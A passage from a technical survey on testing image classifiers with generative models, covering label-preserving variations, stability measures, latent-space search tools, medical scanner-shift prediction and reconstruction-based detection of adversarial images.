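If τ is too large, the model also replaces the details that define the class. A bird may keep its outline and pose but receive the markings of a more common species. When τ is near its maximum, even the outline is lost. No value of τ is safe for every task, since one that preserves the difference between birds and trucks may erase the difference between two finches. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes this "perturb-and-denoise" process as the standard basis for diffusion edits that change a classifier's decision. Purification uses the same process to remove an attacker's changes.

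### Edits steered by class, text or a causal model

During denoising, a class label or a text prompt y can steer the result. A common form of guidance compares the noise predicted with y and without it:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅).

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.25 and 0.20, w = 0 gives 0.25, w = 2 gives 0.35 and w = 7 gives 0.60. Many programs state guidance as 1 + w, so their setting of 1 is w = 0 here. The noisy starting image keeps the layout roughly fixed, while τ and w together control the size of the edit. Too much guidance exaggerates the prompt, so a request for snow on the ground may also whiten the animal standing on it. A mask that limits the edit to certain regions reduces these unwanted changes. Oueslati and colleagues compute the mask from gradients during denoising and let users switch individual concepts on and off.

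The class towards which an image is steered matters as much as the steering strength. Steering towards the true class helps to keep the label but favours typical examples. Steering towards another class produces a counterfactual explanation, an image changed just enough to alter the classifier's decision. Oueslati and colleagues designed their method to produce such images. These often do show the new class, so they are unsuitable for a test that reuses the original label.

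The tester can also use the classifier's behaviour to steer image generation. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, start from random noise instead of a photograph and adjust a small auxiliary network until the generated image makes the classifier fail. Setting the control strength to zero turns the steering off. The steered search finds failures faster than random variation, but the results are not a fair sample of variations. The search may also succeed by changing what the image shows, so that the intended label is no longer correct.

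Another approach uses causal models. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on chest X-rays and mammograms together with facts about each image, such as the type of scanner. To make a variation, they inferred the latent variables specific to the image, replaced the scanner type, and decoded with the same latent variables, which should keep the patient's anatomy fixed. Because scanner type is a category, the tester can't adjust the size of the change continuously. The size depends on which attribute the tester replaces and on what the model has learned about it.

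A generative model that changes the scanner in a chest X-ray may also change signs of disease. In the chest X-ray test sets, pneumonia is present in about 6% of the images from one scanner group and 2% from the other. A model that never receives the diagnosis could therefore associate a slightly cloudy lung with one scanner, and add or remove the cloudiness when the scanner changes. Stammel and colleagues assume a causal graph in which scanner and recorded sex affect the image independently, and acknowledge that changing the recorded sex may also change correlated cues. They leave evaluation by radiologists to future work. As evidence that the variations are realistic, they report that classifiers' results on them often moved in the same direction as on real images from the other scanner or sex.

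### Counting only the label-preserving variations

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variations and the classifier changes its decision on 60 of them. The apparent instability is 6.0%. Raters then look at all the variations and find that 45 no longer show the original class:

| | Decision unchanged | Decision changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still shows the class | 935 | 20 | 955 |
| No longer shows the class | 5 | 40 | 45 |
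| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 955 label-preserving variations changed the decision, so instability is 2.1%, about a third of the first figure. In another 40 cases, the classifier changed its decision because the class had really changed. In the other 5, it kept its label although the image no longer belonged to that class, an error that a stability rate does not count.

Rating only the 60 images whose classification changed would have given 20/960, also 2.1%, with a small fraction of the work. This shortcut fails if many of the other images have lost their class. Raters who see only suspected failures may also reject too readily, so they should see some of the other images too.

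In the example, 95.5% of all variations keep their original label, but only 33% of those that changed the classifier's decision do, because a variation that has really become another class is likely to change the decision. Most published figures cover only variations that changed the decision, since test generators usually keep only the images that a classifier gets wrong.

This applies to Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, who compared five generators. Each produced 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 in handwriting (MNIST), 100 of the digit 5 in photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 20 of pizza (ImageNet). The last generator in the table below handled only the digits. Two people rated each image, 220 people in all, by choosing a class or saying that the image did not belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella call an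 image valid if a person can confidently assign it any class in the domain, even the wrong one. The first figure in each pair is the share of valid images and the second is the share of valid images that kept their class:

| Generator | What it changes | Handwriting | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels, slightly | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | pixels, more visibly | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
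| Sinvad | one entry of the latent code at a time | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | values in the generator's first layers | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | the lines of a vector drawing | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

Sinvad's house numbers show most clearly that a valid image may not keep its label. People recognised 90% of them as digits, but only 9% of those were still a 5. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did worse than Feature Perturbations on house numbers and pizza because it does not keep the generator's internal values within the range observed in training. The pizza figures are weak evidence, however, because the raters agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images, so its 60% is only 6 images.

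Only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images kept their class, although slight pixel changes should rarely turn one digit into another. Some images were probably hard to read before they were altered, because the photographs are small and can include neighbouring digits. Adding unaltered images to the survey would show how often raters reject or mislabel them.

Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of study with 364 raters, using the same search procedure for three types of generator. The search began with 100 codes, took random latent steps, and kept the first image that the classifier got wrong. The table shows how many images were misclassified, how many of those both raters found valid, and how many of the valid ones still showed the original class. All figures are for the larger of two starting step sizes.

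| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. But fewer than half of its CIFAR-10 failures were valid, compared with 5 of 69 for the GAN. The autoencoder's high percentages for teddy bears are based on few images, because it started from real photographs and the classifier correctly labelled only 14 of its 100 reconstructions before any latent code had changed.

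Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger starting step harmed validity or label preservation. But for house numbers from the diffusion model, the share of valid images that kept their class fell from 15 of 26 to 4 of 22 with the larger step. The two settings were also less different than they sound, because the search doubled either step whenever it stopped making progress, so a small starting step could end up large.

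Both studies discarded images on which the two raters disagreed about validity. This can hide instability, because images that people find ambiguous are often hard for classifiers too. If raters had disagreed on 8 of the 20 genuine errors in the worked example and on nothing else, discarding those images would have left 12 errors in 947 images, or 1.3%. Reporting the error rate both with and without the disputed images is safer.

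Simple percentages of agreement can mislead as well. Two raters who each accept 95% of images at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these raters agreed on 94% of images, κ would be only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### Second models and automated checks

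Because human ratings are slow and cost money, testers often use a second classifier to check whether each variation still shows the class. Suppose the tester in the worked example has no raters and discards every variation that the second classifier assigns to another class. This removes 36 of the 45 images that had lost their class, all of them among the 40 that changed the tested classifier's decision. It also removes 12 of the 20 genuine errors, because the second classifier misclassifies those images too. The remaining 952 variations include 12 changed decisions, or 1.3%, of which 8 are genuine errors and 4 are on images that had lost their class.

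If the second classifier misclassified 2% of images and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would discard fewer than one of the 20 on average. But two classifiers trained on similar photographs can learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass, and then both misclassify a cow on a beach. Szegedy and colleagues found that one altered image can fool networks trained on different data, which suggests that even separate training sets don't make the errors independent. A second model with different training data and a different architecture is still preferable, and raters should check a sample of its decisions.

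Using the tested classifier to check the labels of its own test images is worse. Merabishvili and colleagues had people review the images, but only after discarding those that the tested classifier did not assign to the intended class with enough confidence. This removes broken images, but also good ones on which the classifier was unsure and therefore more likely to fail.

Automated validity checks test whether an image resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella tried two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier and reject inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. SelfOracle sets its threshold from the errors on training images alone, while DAIV also needs examples of unsuitable images. Neither checks whether an image has kept its original class, so a 5 that has become a clean 6 passes because it closely resembles the training data.

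The two checks agreed with people's judgements of validity 78% of the time on average. On the pizza images the average was 87%, but only because the checks accepted everything, including all six images that both raters had rejected. The autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges from ImageNet that they could also reconstruct pictures that made no sense as a whole. On handwritten digits, however, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60 of the 75 DeepXplore images that both raters found valid, largely because the background was no longer pure black.

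A perceptual distance from the original is another substitute for raters. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, used LPIPS for this in a comparison of four tools. For each of three datasets they took ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified images and let the tools vary them. Two of the tools, DeepHunter and DeepFault, alter pixels directly. AdvGAN trains a network to produce the alterations, and Sinvad searches an autoencoder's latent space. The first figure is the share of originals for which the tool caused a misclassification, and the second is LPIPS, on which lower means closer to the original:

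| Tool | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 0.45 | 72.0% / 0.23 | 34.0% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 0.17 | 90.0% / 0.61 | 42.6% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 0.12 | 83.8% / 0.29 | 32.0% / 0.30 |
| Sinvad | 89.0% / 0.29 | 52.3% / 0.56 | 100% / 0.94 |

Sinvad's 100% on ImageNet is misleading without the second figure, because its autoencoder could not handle the large photographs and returned invalid images, some of them plain black. Mzoughi and colleagues therefore did not count the result as a success. In Riccio and Tonella's study, Sinvad used a large GAN for ImageNet and did better, so the generator mattered as much as the search.

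LPIPS can easily identify a black image, but it cannot be used to determine whether a variation has kept its label. A dog in a new pose may be far from the original and still be a dog, while closing the small gap in a handwritten 5 can turn it into a 6. The other figures in the table therefore measure how often the classifier's decision changed, including an unknown share of cases in which the image's true class changed too.

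### What the generator cannot vary

Variations that keep the correct label may still cover only some of the changes that matter. A generator learns which attributes occur together in its training data and how often, and this affects the variations it produces.

Attributes that usually occur together become entangled. If most people with glasses in the training photographs are old, the direction learned for glasses will partly be a direction for age. Suppose the two directions, each of length 1, have an inner product of 0.4. A step of 3 towards glasses then also moves the code by 1.2 towards old age, and a changed decision might be due to either. Subtracting the shared part,

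n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂,

gives a direction for glasses that leaves the position along the age direction unchanged. This helps only with attributes that the tester has thought to measure. It may not separate them fully in the images either, since the generator can link two attributes in ways that a straight line in latent space does not capture.

The generator may also learn rare attributes badly or not at all, like the GAN that returned shoes without laces. An attribute found in 0.1% of 50,000 training photographs appears in only 50 of them. GANs are especially prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. Yang and colleagues note that tests based on generative models need enough training data for each kind of variation, which limits their practical use.

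Truncation makes rare attributes even rarer. Suppose an attribute appears only when the code lies more than 3 standard deviations from the average in a particular direction. If codes are normally distributed, this happens about once in 740 samples. With ψ = 0.6, the code must lie more than 5 standard deviations from the average before truncation, which happens about once in 3.5 million samples.

If the generator cannot produce an attribute, no variation tests the classifier on it, which makes the classifier look stable. The classifier was often trained on the same photographs as the generator and may be weakest on these attributes. If the generator draws an attribute badly, the classifier may react to the distortion and look less stable than it is.

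Raters can check whether each picture shows the requested attribute, as well as whether it still shows the original class. Suppose a tester asks for snow in 200 pictures of dogs, and raters see snow in only 30 of them. If the classifier changes its decision on 15 of those 30 and on none of the others, its instability is 7.5% overall but 50% for dogs in snow.

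## Measuring how stable a classifier's decisions are

To measure stability with label-preserving variations of an image, a tester can either count how often random variations change the classifier's decision or search for the smallest change to the latent code that changes the decision. The same image can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Stability rate and smallest change

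Let z be the latent code of image x, G the generator and f the classifier. The stability rate of the image is

s(x) = P(f(G(z′)) = f(x)),

where z′ is a randomly changed code. The tester estimates it as the share of n variations that keep the label. An average of 80% over a test set could mean that every image has a rate of 80%, or that four images in five never change label and the fifth always does, so it helps to report the spread as well.

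The smallest change that flips the decision has the length

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(G(z + δ)) ≠ f(x).

Unlike r(x), the stability rate depends on the step size the tester chose. Both measures depend on the generator, so they can be used to compare two classifiers only if the tester used the same generator and images for both. Inversion error also affects both measures, so the tester should report the result on unchanged reconstructions alongside them.

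Neither measure uses the correct label. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a stability rate of 100%, and no change to the code can flip its decision, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. If 2% of a set of chest X-rays show pneumonia, a classifier that always outputs "no pneumonia" is perfectly stable and 98% accurate, but it misses every pneumonia case.

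A classifier's accuracy on the original images and its stability rate together limit how accurate it can be on label-preserving variations. If it labels 90% of the originals correctly and has a stability rate of 95%, its accuracy on the variations is between 85% and 95%, because the 5% of decisions that change could all be new errors or all be corrections of old ones.

### Sampling and search

Random sampling estimates how often a decision changes under one kind of variation. It is a poor way to find the smallest change to the code that alters the decision, especially when the code is long.

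Suppose a code has 100 entries and the classifier's decision changes across a flat boundary 0.8 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per entry moves the code a distance of about 2, but mostly in directions parallel to the boundary. The movement toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so crossing it takes a draw more than four standard deviations out, which happens about once in 31,600 draws. A tester who draws 1,000 variations will probably see no change in the decision, whereas a search that follows the classifier's gradient can go directly to the boundary.

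If a search finds a change that flips the classifier's decision, we know that a change of that size can flip it, but not how common such changes are. A smaller change might also flip the decision, so the distance found is an upper limit on r(x), and a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. If the search finds nothing, a change that flips the decision may still exist.

For ordinary variation in lighting or pose, the frequency of errors is usually the more important measure, provided that the generated variations resemble real ones. A high stability rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who can search for the worst case.

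### How many variations and how many images

Suppose a tester draws 100 independent variations of one image and none of them changes the decision. If the true flip rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.03, so the tester can be 95% confident that the flip rate is at most about 3%. For n variations with no flips, the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 variations and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. With three flips in 100, the upper limit is 7.6%.

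The limit applies only to the procedure that produced the variations. If a tester drew them with one generator and one step size, the limit doesn't cover larger steps or attributes that the generator can't vary. The limit also doesn't apply to successive images from a search, because each image depends on the one before.

More variations of the same few images don't make up for a small test set. The variance of the average flip rate is approximately

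σ²_between / m + σ²_within / (m · n),

where m is the number of images and n the number of variations of each. The first term comes from differences between images, and increasing n does nothing to it. Suppose 10% of images have a flip rate of 50% and the rest never flip, so that the true average is 5%. With 10,000 variations in total, the standard error is:

| Images | Variations of each | Standard error of the average |
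|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 points |

With only 10 images, there is a 35% chance that none of them is sensitive. The tester would then see no flips in 10,000 variations and, by treating the variations as independent, would claim an average flip rate below 0.03%. Testing one variation of each of 10,000 images gives the best estimate of the average flip rate, but the tester learns almost nothing about any single image. It is often sensible to choose a number of images in between and test several variations of each.

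Software testing studies often report the share of images with at least one flip, but this share depends heavily on n, the number of variations tested per image. An image with a flip rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one flip in 100 variations and is almost certain to have one in 10,000. Two studies that use different values of n can therefore report very different shares for the same classifier.

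### Measuring the worst case in latent space

Buzhinsky and colleagues defined a sampling measure and a search measure. They trained a separate generator for each class. The generators used codes of 64 numbers for handwritten digits and 511 for faces, bedrooms and churches. The classification tasks were to identify the digit, tell male from female faces, and tell bedrooms from churches.

For the sampling measure they changed each code by

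z′ = (z + a · n) / √(1 + a²),

where n is standard normal noise and a sets its strength. This is the rescaled random step in another notation. A decision counts as wrong if it differs from the true class, which makes the measure an accuracy on variations of one image and not quite a stability rate.

The measure is informative for a single image but not when averaged over a whole test set. Buzhinsky and colleagues note that if inverted codes follow the training distribution, the changed codes do too, so the average equals the accuracy on unchanged reconstructions for any value of a. A stability rate avoids this problem because it compares each variation with its own original.

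The search starts from the shrunken code z/√(1 + a²) and looks for the shortest addition that makes the classifier's decision wrong. It uses projected gradient descent to reduce the true class's lead over its strongest rival. Each restart searches only within the shortest distance found so far. The method divides all lengths by the square root of the number of entries in the code, so a typical code has length about 1.

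The results for faces, with a = 0.5, come from five classifiers that differ only in their training. The distances are averages over 600 images:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change | Images that withstood latent changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 | 22.7% |
| Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 | 32.8% |
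| With ordinary augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 | 30.5% |
| With visible noise added | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 | 31.5% |
| With both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 | 24.3% |

Training on noisy images more than tripled the pixel change needed to fool the classifier, but the latent change needed stayed about the same. Latent distances were instead larger for more accurate classifiers. This is partly by definition, since a misclassified image has a distance of zero. That cannot be the main reason, however, because the accuracies differ by less than three percentage points and the distances by about a fifth. On handwritten digits, classifiers that were more resistant to pixel changes were also more resistant to latent changes.

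The table also shows that typical and worst-case results can differ greatly. At a = 0.5, a random step is about 0.45 long, more than four times the average smallest change in the second row. Yet on one face that was difficult for this classifier, it still labelled 82.5% of the random variations correctly, even though it had mislabelled the unchanged reconstruction.

Some of the smallest changes are doubtful evidence against the classifier. About half of those for faces at a = 0.5 had visible artefacts, so the search may have exploited a weakness of the generator. Shrinking the codes further, with a = 1, gave better images. For digits, the search had to go so far that it reached codes on which the generators had little training. Buzhinsky and colleagues also warn that their search overestimates the distances, so it might have ranked the classifiers wrongly. All the classifiers were small,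 with about 300,000 parameters.

### Searching near decision boundaries

Software testers usually want examples of failure more than a distance. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) described a search that needs only the classifier's label and no gradients. It encodes a test image with an autoencoder and adds standard normal noise to make a population of codes. A genetic algorithm then combines and slightly changes the codes. It rejects any whose image still gets the original label, and favours those of the rest that are closest to the original code. The search therefore begins with fairly distant images and moves back towards the boundary.

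To check that the generated images were near the classifier's decision boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its class probabilities varied. On handwritten digits, the variation was 0.75 for 10,000 generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. On a second dataset, it was 0.79 for generated images and 0.02 for test images. The paper describes this dataset as house numbers in the text but as CIFAR-10 in the results. Any changed label counts as a success, but in one of the published examples people cannot tell whether the digit is a 4 or a 9, so the changed label is hardly an error.

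The search was more useful for finding classes that a classifier confuses. Kang and colleagues chose a wrong class as the target and counted how often the search reached it. They then trained classifiers on digits, swapping more of the 0 and 1 labels each time. The search's success rate between these two classes rose well before the error rate on the ordinary test set did. This comparison doesn't require every generated image to be a valid 0 or 1, because it measures how the success rate changes between classifiers.

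Style mixing directs the search toward a specific other class. In the version that Merabishvili and colleagues tested, the generator first draws an image of a chosen class from a random code, so the method doesn't need to invert a photograph. The classifier's scores on this image show the strongest rival classes. The method computes an intermediate code for the original class and one for a rival, then mixes the two in selected layers of the generator with a weight λ. A binary search looks for the smallest λ at which the classifier's label changes, while limits on structural similarity and pixel distance keep the image close to the starting one.

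Binary search is quick, since ten steps locate λ to within about a thousandth of its range. But it is only reliable if a changed label stays changed as λ increases. If the label changes at 0.2 and changes back at 0.3, a search that starts at 0.5 may find the original label there, continue to higher values and miss the change.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a simpler search that uses only truncation. It lowers ψ from 1 in steps and stops at the first change of label. The table gives the number of images, out of 25 with a changed label, that two people accepted as examples of the original class, and the number of random codes used to get there:

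| Search | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 from 504 | 23 from 431 | 13 from 275 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 from 455 | 24 from 392 | 17 from 158 |
| Style mixing, ψ adapted to each code | 15 from 161 | 22 from 169 | 13 from 255 |
| Truncation alone | 19 from 499 | 25 from 93 | 16 from 266 |

The study favours style mixing in its abstract but calls truncation alone the most efficient when it compares the two searches. The counts show no method that was best on every dataset. Truncation alone was far ahead on clothing, adapting ψ worked best on digits, and a fixed ψ did better than either on CIFAR-10. The ratios measure how much searching it took to find an accepted failure, so 11 from 504 does not mean a flip rate of 2%.

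Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the step-by-step search. Their tool, LATTE, takes an image that the classifier labels correctly and a second image, the anchor, from another class. It encodes both and moves the first code part of the way towards the second:

z′ = z + (E/10) · (z_anchor − z).

The default is E = 3, or 30% of the way. The autoencoder replaces each part of the new code with the nearest of 512 learned entries and decodes the result. Each pair of images gives one test image, and different anchors give different directions.

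LATTE counts a failure whenever the label differs from the one for the original image. Duan and colleagues compared it with Sinvad and with Mimicry, a style-mixing tool, starting from the same 100 images. Semantic drift is the distance between the original and the test image in the features of another vision model, DINOv2. Lower drift means that the image stayed closer to the original:

| Classifier | Failures: Sinvad / Mimicry / LATTE | Images with at least one failure | Semantic drift on the dataset |
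|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, digits | 322 / 2,451 / 2,982 | 32% / 99% / 100% | 0.135 / 0.159 / 0.112 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684 / 4,287 / 5,513 | 43% / 98% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.142 / 0.103 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 815 / 5,429 / 6,284 | 42% / 98% / 100% | 0.093 / 0.114 / 0.066 |

LATTE found more failures with less drift in every row. The counts are hard to convert into flip rates, though, because the study gives the budget both as 10,000 test images per original and as 10,000 in total. On digits, the flip rate would be 0.3% in the first case and 30% in the second. For another digit classifier, LeNet-5, the study also reports 2,875 failures at E = 3 in the main comparison but over 4,300 in a later experiment with the same setting.

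Each tool used its own generator, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search method from that of the generator. This matters most on ImageNet, where Mzoughi and colleagues could not get Sinvad's original autoencoder to work. The step-size experiments covered E = 1 to 5 but not the unchanged reconstruction at E = 0, so some of the failures may come from encoding and decoding alone.

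Moving a code towards another class also makes the image likely to lose its original class. The number of failures levelled off at about E = 3 or 4, while the drift kept growing. Beyond E = 5, the images came to resemble the anchors. Neither LPIPS nor the DINOv2 distance can show whether an image has kept its class. Duan and colleagues call the changed labels signs of instability, not proven errors.

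LATTE's second test counts an image as a failure if two classifiers give it different labels. If the image has a single correct class, at least one classifier must be wrong, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the original label still applies. The classifiers disagreed on 2,756 of 10,000 generated digits, 4,726 images of clothing and 4,991 house numbers. Ambiguous images still inflate the count, and the test misses errors when both classifiers give the same wrong label.

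### Comparing generated shifts with real ones

A classifier may fail on many generated images without failing more often in use. Stammel and colleagues examined this by comparing generated changes of scanner and recorded sex with real ones. They used two public collections, one of more than 160,000 chest X-rays and one of more than 290,000 mammograms. The classifiers had to detect pneumonia in the X-rays and assign each mammogram to one of four breast density categories.

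In the X-ray experiments, they trained each classifier on images from one group only, such as one make of scanner. They then tested it on three sets:

- new images from the same group
- real images from the other group
- images from its own group that the generative model had changed to look like the other group

The difference between the first and second results is the real effect of the shift, and the difference between the first and third is the predicted effect. The mammogram classifiers were all trained on images from one type of scanner and tested on images from three others.

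Patients in the two groups may differ in other ways, so Stammel and colleagues discarded real X-rays until the mix of ages and pneumonia cases matched the original group's. They matched the mammograms by breast density. Each generated set had the same size and mix of labels as the real set it was meant to predict.

The researchers used three common architectures and trained each three times from different random starts. This gave 18 classifiers each for the scanner and sex experiments, 36 for the experiments that changed both at once, and nine for the mammograms. For comparison, they altered the original images in five simple ways: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength.

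The X-ray results use average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the pneumonia images ahead of the others, with 1 as a perfect score. The mammogram results use AUC. In the table, "error" is the average difference between the predicted and the real change in performance. The columns for simple alterations give the best of the five in each case, which a tester would not know in advance:

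| Shift | Error, generated images | Error, best simple alteration | Correlation with real change, generated / best simple | Direction correct, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner (Philips; IDC) | 0.017; 0.032 | 0.041; 0.031 | 0.93 / 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex (male; female) | 0.013; 0.011 | 0.018; 0.017 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, four combinations | 0.003 to 0.032 | 0.011 to 0.083 | 0.95 / 0.44 | 100% |
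| Mammogram scanner (2000D; Lorad; Clearview) | 0.031; 0.007; 0.003 | 0.033; 0.004; 0.013 | 0.69 / lower | 96% |

The generated images predicted the real changes better than the simple alterations did in most cases. They were especially good at predicting whether a shift would help or harm. In the IDC comparison, the classifiers did better on the other scanner's images, an improvement that only the generated images predicted.

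The predicted sizes of the changes were less reliable. The simple alterations predicted almost no change from a new mammogram scanner, so their errors were roughly equal to the real drop. For the 2000D scanner, the generated images had almost the same error, so they predicted only a small part of the drop.

The correlation of 0.93 for X-ray scanners also needs careful interpretation because it combines classifiers under a harmful shift with classifiers under a helpful one. Two well-separated groups produce a high correlation even if there is no relationship within either. Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of every pair of classifiers, was only 0.49. If all nine classifiers in one group got worse and all nine in the other got better, the pairs with one classifier from each group would be enough to give a τ of 0.53. The test may therefore have shown which shift was harmful without showing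 which classifier would perform best under it, which is what a hospital choosing between classifiers needs to know.

Each real comparison set also had few pneumonia cases, between 54 and 247. Training more classifiers doesn't reduce the resulting uncertainty, because they are all tested on the same patients. Stammel and colleagues give no significance tests for the correlations because the measurements are not independent.

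The generative model was also trained on images from the target scanners, though not from the patients in the test. The method can therefore help a hospital that has images from a new scanner but no diagnoses for them yet. It cannot predict how a classifier will perform on a scanner whose images were not in the generative model's training data. It also measures average performance, so it doesn't confirm that a low stability rate for one image predicts a failure on that patient's next X-ray.

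### Certificates of semantic robustness

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's decision stays the same for every change in a stated range. Most certificates cover small pixel changes or simple geometric changes such as rotation. Semantic certificates cover changes to what the image shows, such as an object's shape or the weather.

Two earlier methods, ApproxLine and GCERT, certify a classifier's decisions over a range of changes in a generator's latent space. The certificate covers the images the generator produces within that range. If the generator renders a change badly, the certificate does not apply to real photographs of that change.

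Yang and colleagues avoid the generator by rotating an image's vector from one text prompt towards another, as in the gyoza example. The rotation takes place in the plane that the two prompts' vectors define. The classifier chooses the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image vector, so after a rotation by an angle φ the score of class c is

S_c(φ) = a_c · cos φ + b_c · sin φ + k_c,

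where the three constants depend on the image and the class. Subtracting the scores of two classes gives an expression of the same form, and it is easy to solve for the angles at which it equals zero.

Suppose the predicted class leads its only serious rival by 0.10 · cos φ − 0.10 · sin φ + 0.02. The lead is 0.12 at φ = 0 and first reaches zero at about 53°, where cos φ = 0.6 and sin φ = 0.8, so the decision holds at every angle from 0° up to that point. With more rivals, the decision holds until the first one catches up. This calculation can't miss a short stretch where the label changes, as sampling points along the path could.

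The proof is exact for the path, but to define the path, Yang and colleagues assume that the inner product with a prompt's vector measures how strongly an image shows the attribute, and that everything outside the plane is unrelated to the attribute. If the vector of a real photograph of triangular gyoza lies off this path, the certificate doesn't apply to it. The proof also starts from the image vector and doesn't cover the network that computes it, so an attacker who changes a few pixels can move the vector off the certified path.

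## Detecting adversarial inputs from their reconstruction

Reconstruction-based detectors invert an incoming image into a latent code, regenerate the image from that code without changing it, and check the result for signs of an attack. They may measure the distance between the two images, use a second network to find a pattern in the reconstruction, or test whether the image can be reproduced as a member of the class the classifier reported. Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2024.

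### Distance between the input and its reconstruction

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa designed Defense-GAN (2018) for purification. It inverts the input by gradient descent from several random starts and gives the classifier the reconstruction G(z*) instead of the original. The same reconstruction can also be used to detect adversarial inputs, by flagging any input whose distance from its reconstruction exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images.

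This method needs no examples of attacks, and it should work on any attack whose changes the generator cannot reproduce. But the generator can't reproduce many clean images exactly either. In Lin and colleagues' inversion experiment on CIFAR-10, the encoder followed by descent had a mean squared error of 0.08 on clean images, with a spread of 0.04, presumably from image to image. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, the reconstruction stays the same, and the changes are unrelated to the inversion error. The squared errors then add up, and the attack contributes at most 0.004, even if pixels run from −1 to 1. That is a tenth of the variation between clean images, so the attack would be hard to detect from pixel distance.

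Lin and colleagues' own system, InvGAN, therefore measures the distance in the classifier's features:

A(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(G(z*))‖,

where Φ is the classifier without its last layer. To change the label, an attack has to change these features, so a perturbation that is tiny in pixels can be large here. Inversion error changes the features too, though. The paper promises an experiment showing that feature distance works better than pixel distance, but its results section doesn't contain one.

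The table shows how well the feature distance detected two attacks that targeted only the classifier. The budget for the fast gradient sign method was 0.3 of the brightness range on digits and clothing, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and faces. The accuracy column gives the share of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly after InvGAN reconstructed them.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy after InvGAN | AUC, Defense-GAN | AUC, InvGAN |
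|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fast gradient sign | 78% | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Digits | Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| Clothing | Fast gradient sign | 28% | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| Clothing | Carlini–Wagner | 87% | 0.775 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 60% | 0.652 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 58% | 0.682 | 0.837 |
| Faces | Fast gradient sign | 90% | 0.875 | 0.904 |
| Faces | Carlini–Wagner | 92% | 0.734 | 0.776 |

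Lin and colleagues conclude that purification and detection complement each other because one succeeds when the other fails. The results on clothing images support this. The large fast-gradient changes survived purification but were easy to detect, while the small Carlini–Wagner changes were harder to detect but mostly disappeared in the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, however, both purification and detection did poorly. The generator is probably the reason, since the classifier got only 66% of the clean CIFAR-10 images right after reconstruction.

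An AUC of 0.813 is also less useful than it may sound. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with this AUC would catch only about 35% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (These attacks ignored the defence; an attack built to get past it brought the CIFAR-10 AUC down to 0.55.)

### Near-perfect detection on handwritten characters

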